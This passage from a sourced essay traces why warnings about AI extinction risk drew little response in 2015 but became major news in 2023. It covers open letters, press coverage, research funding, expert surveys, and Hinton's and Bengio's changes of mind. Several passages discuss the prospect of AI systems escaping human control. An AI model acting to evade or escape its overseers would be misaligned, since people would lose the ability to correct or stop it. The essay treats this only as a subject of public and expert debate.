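Journalists moved Hawking and Musk to the front. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* opened with them, and its headline said nearly the opposite of the truth, since the signatories wanted more research. The report itself was fairer and mentioned the economic questions, but it ended with Hawking's earlier remark that AI could end the human race. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, written for the technology site CNET, Statt (2015) began with a "sociopathic supercomputer"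 that might enslave mankind, though he did say it was decades away. Gizmodo, another technology site, ran the headline *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*. Some coverage was sober, such as AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), which listed weapons, liability for driverless cars and loss of control as matters the signatories thought deserved study.

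Popular Science published its rebuttal within days. The writer called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair", pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped draft it, and accused journalists of lying to their readers. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to both the letter and the attached document, told the magazine that the purpose was to calm the hysteria about superintelligence. Superintelligence was one thing you could worry about, he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed at the coverage. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

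The rebuttal overcorrected, because Russell and colleagues did discuss superintelligence at some length, and the institute existed to reduce risks of that size. Shortly after the article appeared, Musk gave the institute $10 million, and the writer added a note conceding that the article had underplayed the organisers' interest in the subject. The two sides of the letter reflect a compromise between people who feared a catastrophe and people who wanted to get on with making AI work properly, and both groups could sign its four paragraphs.

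The mildness of the 2015 letter may not explain why so little followed, because most people never read it and saw only the headlines, of which there were many. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed 13 outlets for the institute in a sample of the coverage, including *The Independent*, *The Telegraph* and CNBC. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) mentioned a great deal of national and international attention after only three days. A casual reader of the news in January 2015 could easily have concluded that the world's leading AI experts wanted to protect humanity from machines, which is roughly what a casual reader learned in May 2023.

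### Hawking, Musk and Gates as a test of fame

Before the 2015 letter appeared, two of the best-known people in science and technology had already given starker warnings. ITPro's article on the letter, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, noted that Musk had spoken of the potential for "a dangerous outcome" from AI research. In December 2014, when the BBC asked Hawking about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* immediately added that others were less gloomy.

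Bill Gates joined them on 28 January 2015, in a Reddit question-and-answer session. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quotes him as expecting machines to do many jobs first, without great harm if people managed this well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He said he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. But the week before, he had told an interviewer that he wasn't trying to stop AI or slow it down.

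If fame were enough to give the warnings traction, they should have gained it in 2015, when Musk, Hawking and Gates were voicing them. Few people who signed the 2023 extinction statement were as widely known as those three, and Gates himself was one of the few. The 2015 warnings did get attention. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015". But the panic didn't lead to much. In March 2016 a Reddit user asked Gates whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulating. According to the World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016), he still thought the issue worth discussing but hadn't seen any concrete proposal for regulating AI.

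Official documents also suggest that governments gave little weight to the warnings from Hawking and Musk. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) cites American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 that never mention the collapse of society among the risks of AI. Kayser-Bril thinks they were right to leave it out, and so has no motive to understate how seriously governments took the two men.

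Fame alone therefore did not produce lasting traction. Whether expertise would have remains an open question, because none of the three was an AI researcher, as their critics emphasised. The second Popular Science article contrasted their warnings with answers from people who worked on deep learning, several of whom had just signed the letter. Bengio and Facebook's head of AI, Yann LeCun, both played down the danger. A co-founder of Vicarious, an AI company that Musk had invested in to keep an eye on the technology, said the company was doing nothing about superintelligence. Two of its founders had also signed the letter. A reader who looked past the headlines would have found celebrities on one side and, apparently, the experts on the other. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures in 2015 showed that they favoured research into safe AI, but not that either man feared extinction.

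### Money for a new field

The 2015 letter achieved what its signatories had asked for. Musk announced his $10 million gift four days after the letter appeared and presented it as a response. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him pointing to "all these leading AI researchers" who thought safety important, and agreeing with them. He had already been alarmed for months, so they can hardly have convinced him of the danger, but they may well have shown him that there were respectable people to give the money to.

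The institute invited proposals and received almost 300. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that worked closely with it on the selection, found more good proposals than Musk's money for that round would cover and added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, later head of the AI company Anthropic, was among the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess the first round. In July the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). One team studied how AI systems could explain their decisions to people, and three worked on machines that learn what people want by watching them, as Russell had suggested. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported a £1 million grant to the two universities and said the grant would make Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute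 the world's largest centre for research on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described the grants as the first set explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It also recorded as a weakness that deep learning, which later led to ChatGPT, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and long application forms had put off some of the leading laboratories.

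The eminent signatories of the 2015 letter persuaded donors to fund the field and gave academics a reason to enter it. Donors and researchers were the letter's intended audience. News coverage gave the public another story about Musk, and even the Oxford Martin School's news item on the university grants was titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

### The two texts of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a public, verifiable halt in training, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits and legal liability for harm. It posed four questions to readers, about propaganda, jobs, whether people should build minds that might replace them, and whether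 they should risk losing control of civilisation. A reader could therefore support the pause because of concerns about propaganda or jobs, without worrying about extinction.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell, Bengio and several non-profits. Somebody shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false signatures. By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and it called the media coverage intense. It believed that the letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern". This is close to the timing explanation, although the institute might have preferred to credit its own letter. As in 2015, journalists put the celebrities first, and Fortune (2023) led with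 Musk and Wozniak.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed two months later. In 22 words, it compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote in a short preamble that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern. Because the statement was a single sentence, it also left signatories very little to disagree about. According to the trade news site CIO Dive, more than 300 people had signed when it came out, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

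| | 2015 letter | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 January 2015 | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | About 450 words | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Request | More research on robust and beneficial AI | A halt of at least six months, then regulation | No specific measure |
| Addressee | By implication, AI researchers and funders | AI companies, then governments | Nobody in particular |
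| Signatures | Over 70 at release, now 11,251 | Over 1,100 in the first reports, now 31,810 | Over 300 at release |
| Well-known signatories | Hawking, Musk, Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis | Musk, Wozniak, Russell, Bengio | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis, Gates |
| Typical headline | Hawking and Musk, or dangerous machines | Musk and Wozniak | AI executives and extinction |
| Response | $10 million from Musk and 37 research projects, but no laws | Intense coverage, but no leading company paused | Worldwide coverage, with public replies from Rishi Sunak and the White House |

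The signatories overlap considerably. At least 11 of the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's page were among the early signatories of the 2015 letter. Musk, Wozniak, Russell, Bengio, Tallinn and Tegmark signed both of the institute's letters. Selman told Popular Science in 2015 that superintelligence wasn't much of a worry, but in 2023 he signed both the call for a pause and the statement on extinction.

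Many of the same people issued the warnings in 2015 and 2023, but the results were very different, so timing seems a likely explanation. However, the 2023 signatories also made different requests, in texts of different lengths and in much stronger language, and any of these changes might have helped.

Length is the easiest explanation to dismiss, because the pause letter was longer than the 2015 letter and journalists still covered it heavily. The 22-word statement fits in a headline, which must have been useful.

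It is harder to tell whether a demand makes the difference, but another letter from 2015 provides a partial test. In July, the Future of Life Institute published an appeal for an international treaty banning autonomous weapons. The institute had also organised the January letter, and Musk and Hawking supported both, but WGBH (2015), a Boston broadcaster, noted that the July letter was much more forceful in tone. More than 1,000 scientists and researchers had signed it by the time it came out, compared with about 70 for the January letter. A clear demand may therefore have attracted support more quickly, although the institute was also better known by July. In September 2026, ministers and United Nations officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty.

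The extinction statement, by contrast, made no demand, yet Sunak wrote in reply that his government was looking at it very carefully. In both 2015 and 2023, one appeal made a demand and the other did not. Neither of the 2015 appeals led to legislation, while both of the 2023 appeals became major political news. The date therefore predicts the outcome better than the presence of a demand does. However, four cases are very few, and weapons are a different subject from extinction, which people may find easier to picture or easier to ignore.

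The strength of the language is the most serious of the three. No group of leading AI developers signed anything about extinction before 2023. Hawking had used equally strong language in 2014, to little lasting effect, so strong words from a celebrity were not enough. They might have been enough if Hinton and Hassabis had used them in 2015. The letters again lack the case that would test this, because many of the 2015 signatories would not have signed a stronger text.

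The Future of Life Institute, which organised both letters, had also changed. In 2015 it relied entirely on volunteers, and Open Philanthropy noted that nobody with professional public relations experience took part in the grants programme. The institute now employs more than 35 people. The pause letter gathered nearly three times as many signatures as the 2015 letter, and the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence gathered over four times as many as the pause letter. Part of that growth surely reflects a larger mailing list.

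### The choice not to campaign

The early warnings may also have reached so few people because those most worried about AI were not trying very hard to reach the public. The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference kept journalists away. Krakovna and Selman wanted to reassure the public. Open Philanthropy listed public attention as a possible downside of its grant because it might lead to counterproductive regulation, though on balance it expected the research to make such regulation less likely. Russell had also thought in 2014 that regulating basic research was misdirected.

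The Future of Life Institute had good reason to be cautious in 2015. It needed AI researchers to take the problem seriously, and they would probably have stopped listening if they had been compared to the builders of a doomsday machine. Yann LeCun is unlikely to have signed the pause letter in 2015. With a public campaign, the institute would have lost many of the signatories who made its letter impressive.

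The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the clearest change in strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded this small non-profit in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI, but later came to think that AI might be dangerous. For most of the next two decades it mainly did technical research on how to design an AI that people could control. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities during 2023 towards policy and public communication. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people. In 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

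The public paid little attention to warnings about AI risk before 2023, even though people had tried to reach it. The institute organised public conferences called Singularity Summits from 2006, and both the *San Francisco Chronicle* and American public radio had reported on its ideas by 2011. Hawking and Musk spoke to a far larger audience than any non-profit could have reached. But nobody before ChatGPT tried a sustained campaign, with staff, a budget and specific demands that voters could put to politicians. Such a campaign might have done better than a series of interviews.

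The institute turned to the public within about a year of ChatGPT's release, after it had come to regard human extinction as the default outcome of further progress. Its growing pessimism about the technical work might have been reason enough to campaign. But if capable chatbots contributed to that pessimism, or made a campaign look more likely to succeed, the decision was partly a result of timing and can't be counted as a separate cause.

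### Whether the industry drove the coverage

Some critics think the warnings gained public attention in 2023 because they had become useful to AI companies. Kayser-Bril contrasts the industry with the cigarette manufacturers, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. On this account, AI executives found a cleverer tactic, which was to talk about a future catastrophe. This made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and presented the executives as the only people able to control what they had made. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened to cost the companies money. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United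 States.

Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a plot, and thinks it more likely that executives just noticed how well the story worked. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) made a related objection on the day the statement came out. It accepts that AI might go rogue, but argues that the people who control the technology are a greater and more urgent danger. It also argues that the regulations industry leaders had proposed would entrench those leaders' own position, and that anyone who really believed existing systems might kill everybody ought to shut down the data centres at once.

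The executives influenced how journalists told the story. The Center for AI Safety had presented its extinction statement as a warning from scientists, and its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio before any company. But the German broadcaster DW headlined its report *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for Australia's ABC, described the world's biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison". Whatever the executives' motives, a warning that a product might kill people makes a better story when it comes from the product's manufacturer than when it comes from a professor.

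However, this does not easily explain the whole change, because the pause letter got intense coverage two months before the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed anything about extinction. They were not among the pause letter's prominent signatories, and the halt in training it called for would have hurt the leading companies. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail. Musk's name helped the letter get attention, and Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed it then paused their own work, which makes their sincerity doubtful. But Musk had been warning about AI since before the 2015 letter. Industry support was not new either, since DeepMind's founders and senior people at Google, Microsoft and Facebook had all signed in 2015.

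*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, one of whose seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, offers a more general reply. It argues that executives have dominated policy debates in many industries because they have money and access, which those in tobacco and energy used to play down the dangers. The prominence of AI executives in 2023 therefore needs no special explanation. Frightening politicians about one's own product is also a risky way to avoid regulation. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion in 2023. This fits the paper's simpler explanation that ChatGPT drew the interest, but does not prove it, because investors could also have been responding to talk of enormously powerful machines.

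In July 2023, Fortune (2023) also traced the headlines about AI, the investment in it and the disagreement among experts to the release of ChatGPT. The article reported on another open letter, in which some 1,300 experts played down AI's threat to humanity.

The most useful evidence on the order of events comes from the critics. In their article of 30 May, Lazar and colleagues called 2023 the year in which extinction risk from AI "went mainstream", and noted that Downing Street had already invoked it and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The executives' statement could not yet have affected the situation they described. Company leaders may have been making the case to governments in private before then, so this doesn't rule out that they influenced politicians. But extinction risk was in the news, and on the agenda of at least two governments, before the heads of the three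 leading AI companies jointly told the public that their technology might cause it.

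## Why most AI researchers dismissed the risk, and why some changed their minds

Before 2023, a reporter who wanted a second opinion on a warning from Hawking or Russell could easily find an AI researcher who thought it wrong or premature. The warning then became one side of a disagreement among experts. The sceptics were often the people building the technology, so readers had reason to side with them.

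In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Ramez Naam, a writer and former Microsoft employee, collected the opinions of researchers who doubted the risk, to counter the warnings from Musk, Hawking and Gates. A reply on the blog Slate Star Codex, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, listed senior professors and respected industry scientists who had spoken strongly about extreme risk or about superintelligence arriving soon. The blogger denied that the two lists amounted to a real controversy, but a casual reader would have seen eminent people on both sides.

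Disagreement among experts does not reassure everyone. A blogger at Econlib (2017), an economics site, said he might know nothing about AI but knew what it meant when experts were sharply divided, and he would not relax until Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom did. That attitude is sensible towards a danger nobody could reverse, but it is much harder for a minister to adopt than for a worried reader, because a minister has to justify spending money or restricting an industry and can always wait for the experts to agree.

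### The objections

The sceptics worked in a field with a long history of disappointment. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes how AI researchers, after several collapses in funding and reputation, gave up trying to build a whole mind and worked on separate abilities such as vision and speech. Questions about what would happen if anyone did build a whole mind came to seem distant, even silly. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who worried about extinction long before most of his colleagues did, also blamed the dismissal on the field's culture and its history of failed hype.

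In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the field's main professional association, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work. Russell and his co-authors quoted this sceptical panel in the document attached to the 2015 letter. Bart Selman, who helped organise the meeting, told The New Yorker that the mood was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". But David McAllester, who led the discussion of the long term, thought it would be hubris to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years.

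The sceptics' case rested mostly on how far away human-level AI seemed. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it "eons away" and the whole discussion ridiculous. The best-known version of the argument came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was by then chief scientist at Baidu. In Splinter's February 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how anyone could work on it productively now.

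Ng also had a technical argument. Translation programs had been trained on almost all the matching English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and nobody could say when someone would find them.

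The Mars comparison made the worry sound absurd, although Ng was claiming only that he could see nothing useful to do about it yet. One commenter pointed this out in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 forum discussion ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"). Another expected the remark to make the subject seem slightly more like a weird problem for weird people again. Ng used the line for years. Fortune (2016) reported that at a conference in March 2016 he added that he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject, but he didn't want to be on one.

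Researchers also said that nobody had described how the systems they were building could become dangerous. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that popular fears of AI rested on confusing intelligence with autonomy, because a program can be very good at solving problems without setting its own goals. Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked Yoshua Bengio about machines that improve themselves until nobody can control them. Bengio answered that nobody built AI that way, and that learning programs improved slowly, from millions of examples, and only at a specialised task.

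Yann LeCun thought it was too early to work on making human-level AI safe. He told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that nobody has yet invented the design that will produce it, so trying to make it safe is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Russell replied to such objections that a machine needs only a badly chosen objective and enough ability to pursue it to be dangerous. But he was arguing about machines in general, while the sceptics could point to a particular machine and show how little it could do.

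The remaining objection was that AI was already causing, or would soon cause, harms that deserved more attention. Bengio told Knight that he worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. Ng, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, complained that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be preparing for job losses. By 2017, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he was saying that the hype about evil AI whitewashed that problem. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a collection of interviews with 23 leading figures in the field, the futurist Martin Ford (2018) listed hacking, bias and autonomous weapons before loss of control, which he called a "much more futuristic and speculative danger".

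ChatGPT weakened the objection about distance and, to some extent, the one about mechanism. It didn't answer the objection about present harms, and if anything it added to those harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, argues that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with the dangers AI poses today. All three work in AI, two of them at universities in Montreal, where Bengio also works.

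### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni tried to show with a survey that AI researchers were not alarmed. In March 2016 the field's main association sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it usually elects for at least a decade of significant work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

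Etzioni combined the last two groups, and Inverse reported that 92.5% of the experts thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or impossible. He described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review published his article in September 2016 under a headline saying that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell's main complaint, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, was that Etzioni had not asked the experts about a threat. Allan Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell suggested that the same answers would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They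 also noted that nobody ignores climate change on the grounds that its worst effects are decades away.

Bostrom had earlier surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers about both timing and harm. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that the researchers strongly expected machines to match people at most professions within the century, but thought the date very hard to predict. Dafoe and Russell added that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

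This is weaker evidence of alarm about extinction than it sounds. Only 29 of the 100 replied, and people who find such questions silly are probably less likely to answer them. Dafoe and Russell also combined two answers, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", and a researcher might have chosen the milder one while thinking of mass unemployment.

The two surveys do not contradict each other. Most of the fellows who replied to Etzioni thought superintelligence was a long way off, and a few eminent researchers in Bostrom's survey thought the eventual outcome might be bad. Russell held both views. But someone who saw only the headline in MIT Technology Review would have concluded that the experts had looked into the matter and found nothing to fear. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his data, but agreed with his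 critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

### Russell's standing among deep-learning researchers

AI researchers dismissed Hawking because he did not work in their field. Russell was an AI researcher, but Krueger, who studied under Bengio, remembers people in his part of the field writing Russell off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning had replaced. Deep learning was then succeeding at one task after another, so the press wanted to hear from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Krueger recalls that all three played down the danger. When he told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they were usually polite and went on to talk about their own research.

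This is one participant's recollection from about a decade later, and Krueger had been worried from the start. Ford's book gives it some indirect support, because Ford divided his interviewees by their attitude to deep learning and placed Russell outside the deep-learning group, among the generalists and specialists in probability. The label "good old-fashioned AI" was still unfair, because it usually refers to programs built from hand-written rules and logic, and Russell's work on probability departed from them.

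If Krueger is right, a speaker's credibility depended on who was listening. A newspaper reader would trust Russell because he had written the standard textbook, but a young researcher in Montreal would discount him because he belonged to a school of AI that had lost out to deep learning. This partly supports the messenger explanation, since researchers who wouldn't listen to Russell might have listened to a founder of deep learning. But in 2015 the founders of deep learning did not think the danger was close enough to warn about.

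### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton had doubted for years that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. A New Yorker article published in November 2015 describes a conversation he had with Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said he was without hope, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he did the research, and Hinton admitted that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. When the reporter then asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

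By May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of when machines would become more intelligent than people had changed much more than his view of the danger. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him as saying he had thought such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his new, tentative estimate as 5 to 20 years. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

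Hinton's reasons had to do with the machines. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, reports that Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. He had once answered an interview request by writing that Fox News was an "oxy moron", with a space, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It replied that he was calling Fox fake news. When he pointed out the space, it astonished him by adding that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin. For most of his career, he had thought his work might take a century to succeed.

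Hinton had also come to think that digital intelligence might be better than the biological kind. Many copies of a program can study different material and then share what they have learned by exchanging parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a neural network has learned. People have to use language, and Bengio, who found the argument persuasive, puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would need about 13,000 years to read out a trillion parameters of 16 bits each. Hinton could have made this argument before ChatGPT, since it depends only on how computers work, but it became alarming once the programs had learned something worth sharing.

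His remarks to The New Yorker are a rare example of a leader of deep learning publicly expressing doubt, before ChatGPT, about whether people could control AI. They do not seem to have changed his reputation, since Fortune could still describe him in 2023 as having "serious second thoughts". They are a weak test of what his name could have achieved in 2015, because he made them in passing, in a long profile of somebody else, about machines he placed 55 years away. But they suggest that his eminence had little effect until he could also say that the danger was near.

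### What changed Bengio's mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reviewing Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019. He read the argument carefully, understood it and became more aware of the risk, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course and that the danger was far in the future. A later survey of AI experts by Severin Field suggests that some sceptics didn't know the arguments, but this can't have been Bengio's reason.

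When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it usually gave at least the appearance of reasoning. He had argued in his own papers that deliberate reasoning would require ingredients that were still missing. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably made no fundamental change beyond using more computing power and more or better training. He had previously expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, and now expected it in 5 to 20 years.

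Bengio dates the growth of his concern to the winter and spring of 2023, when he signed the pause letter, began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make a capable AI agent controllable. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he responds to the objection that nobody could have written rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers, which is close to LeCun's point about turbojets. "I used to think exactly like this," he writes, but with more than 100 million people using ChatGPT, he thought AI was well past that stage.

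People are not always reliable about why they changed their minds, and Bengio describes his old forecast inconsistently, as 20 to 100 years in one place and as decades to centuries in another. But in 2016 he told Knight that he would be convinced a machine understood language if it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would. He said the field was still far from that. In 2023 anyone could watch a chatbot do more or less this, so his change of mind fits a standard he had set seven years earlier.

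LeCun knew the same systems and remained unconvinced, so capable machines were not enough to persuade everyone. Personal circumstances mattered too. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, notes that Hinton left Google at 75, partly because of his age, and leaving made it easier for him to speak. Bengio admits that he had been "looking the other way", since it is painful to think that one's life's work might do great harm, and he says that he often thinks about his young grandchild. But he already had a career to protect in 2019, and what he describes as new is the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In January 2026, however, he told Goldman (2026), a reporter for Fortune, that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin".

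Hinton and Bengio emerged as new messengers in 2023 partly because AI had advanced. By their own accounts, recent systems persuaded them that dangerous machines might be close, and they could not have given the same warning in 2015 without believing that. They may still have persuaded people whom ChatGPT alone would not have worried. But any division of credit between the messengers and the timing has to account for the technology's role in prompting their warnings.

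### What researchers said anonymously

Surveys show whether others in the field also changed their minds, as Hinton and Bengio did. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, ran the first of a series with Dafoe and two other colleagues (*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). Grace and colleagues repeated it in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and in the autumn of 2023. Each time, they wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading conferences or in leading journals.

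| Survey | Researchers who replied | Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that last interval, and Hinton and Bengio also issued public warnings, so either the models or the warnings may have influenced the respondents. The models seem the more likely influence, because the respondents were specialists forecasting what machines would be able to do and could try the new models themselves.

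Researchers had come to expect very capable AI sooner, but they didn't think it was more likely to end in disaster. In 2022, 48% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% did, depending on how Grace and her colleagues worded the question. Hinton, too, mostly changed his mind about the timing, as he had already doubted in 2015 that people could control such machines.

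The 2022 survey also shows how much concern existed before the public had heard of ChatGPT. Dorsey, in *Are AI Experts Worried About Its Threat to Humanity?*, reports that 82% of respondents were concerned about highly advanced AI, meaning that they read a short statement of Russell's argument and judged that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. In 2016 the figure was 70%. In a separate 2022 survey, cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, 36% of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

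Journalists who called AI researchers heard little of this. Krueger told Canada's parliament that human extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. If he is right, researchers seemed more confident in public than they were in private, and the pause letter and the extinction statement mattered partly because they made it safer to say publicly what many had already said in survey responses.

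But answering 5% on an anonymous survey is very different from being worried. About four in five of those invited in 2016 didn't reply, and response rates were even lower in the later surveys. Some who did reply may never have considered the question before. The forecasts also varied greatly with the wording of the question. When Grace and her colleagues asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, the date respondents gave for an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116. A 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

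### Whether the doubt was reasonable

The sceptics of 2016 had good evidence that machines were a long way from human intelligence. Etzioni's institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Thousands of teams entered, according to Inverse, and none scored above 60%. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni wrote that he was unimpressed by AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go, because it had learned from 30 million positions, far more material than a student has when preparing for an exam. He reasonably asked to see evidence before he worried.

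Events in the same period suggested that researchers were poor at predicting progress in their own field. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later, according to The New Yorker, Google announced a program that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the program didn't understand what it saw. By 2019 Etzioni's own institute had a program that scored over 90% on the science exam. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even insiders often think an important technology is decades away when it is five years away.

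The experts' disagreement should also have been a warning. Two of the people Ford interviewed in 2018 were willing to give a date for human-level AI on the record. Ray Kurzweil of Google said 2029, and Rodney Brooks said 2200. Given that spread, a researcher could reasonably expect a late date, but had little basis for assuring the public that an early one was impossible.

Bengio has since said he was wrong and short-sighted to ignore the possible harmful uses of his work. He compares his field's disagreement to the one between Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution is good practice when a scientist is deciding what to believe, but decisions about what to do call for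 Szilard's. When reporters before 2023 asked AI researchers about the end of the world, most of the answers played down the possibility, as Fermi had, and readers could easily take them as advice that nothing needed doing.

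## News coverage and web searches before and after ChatGPT

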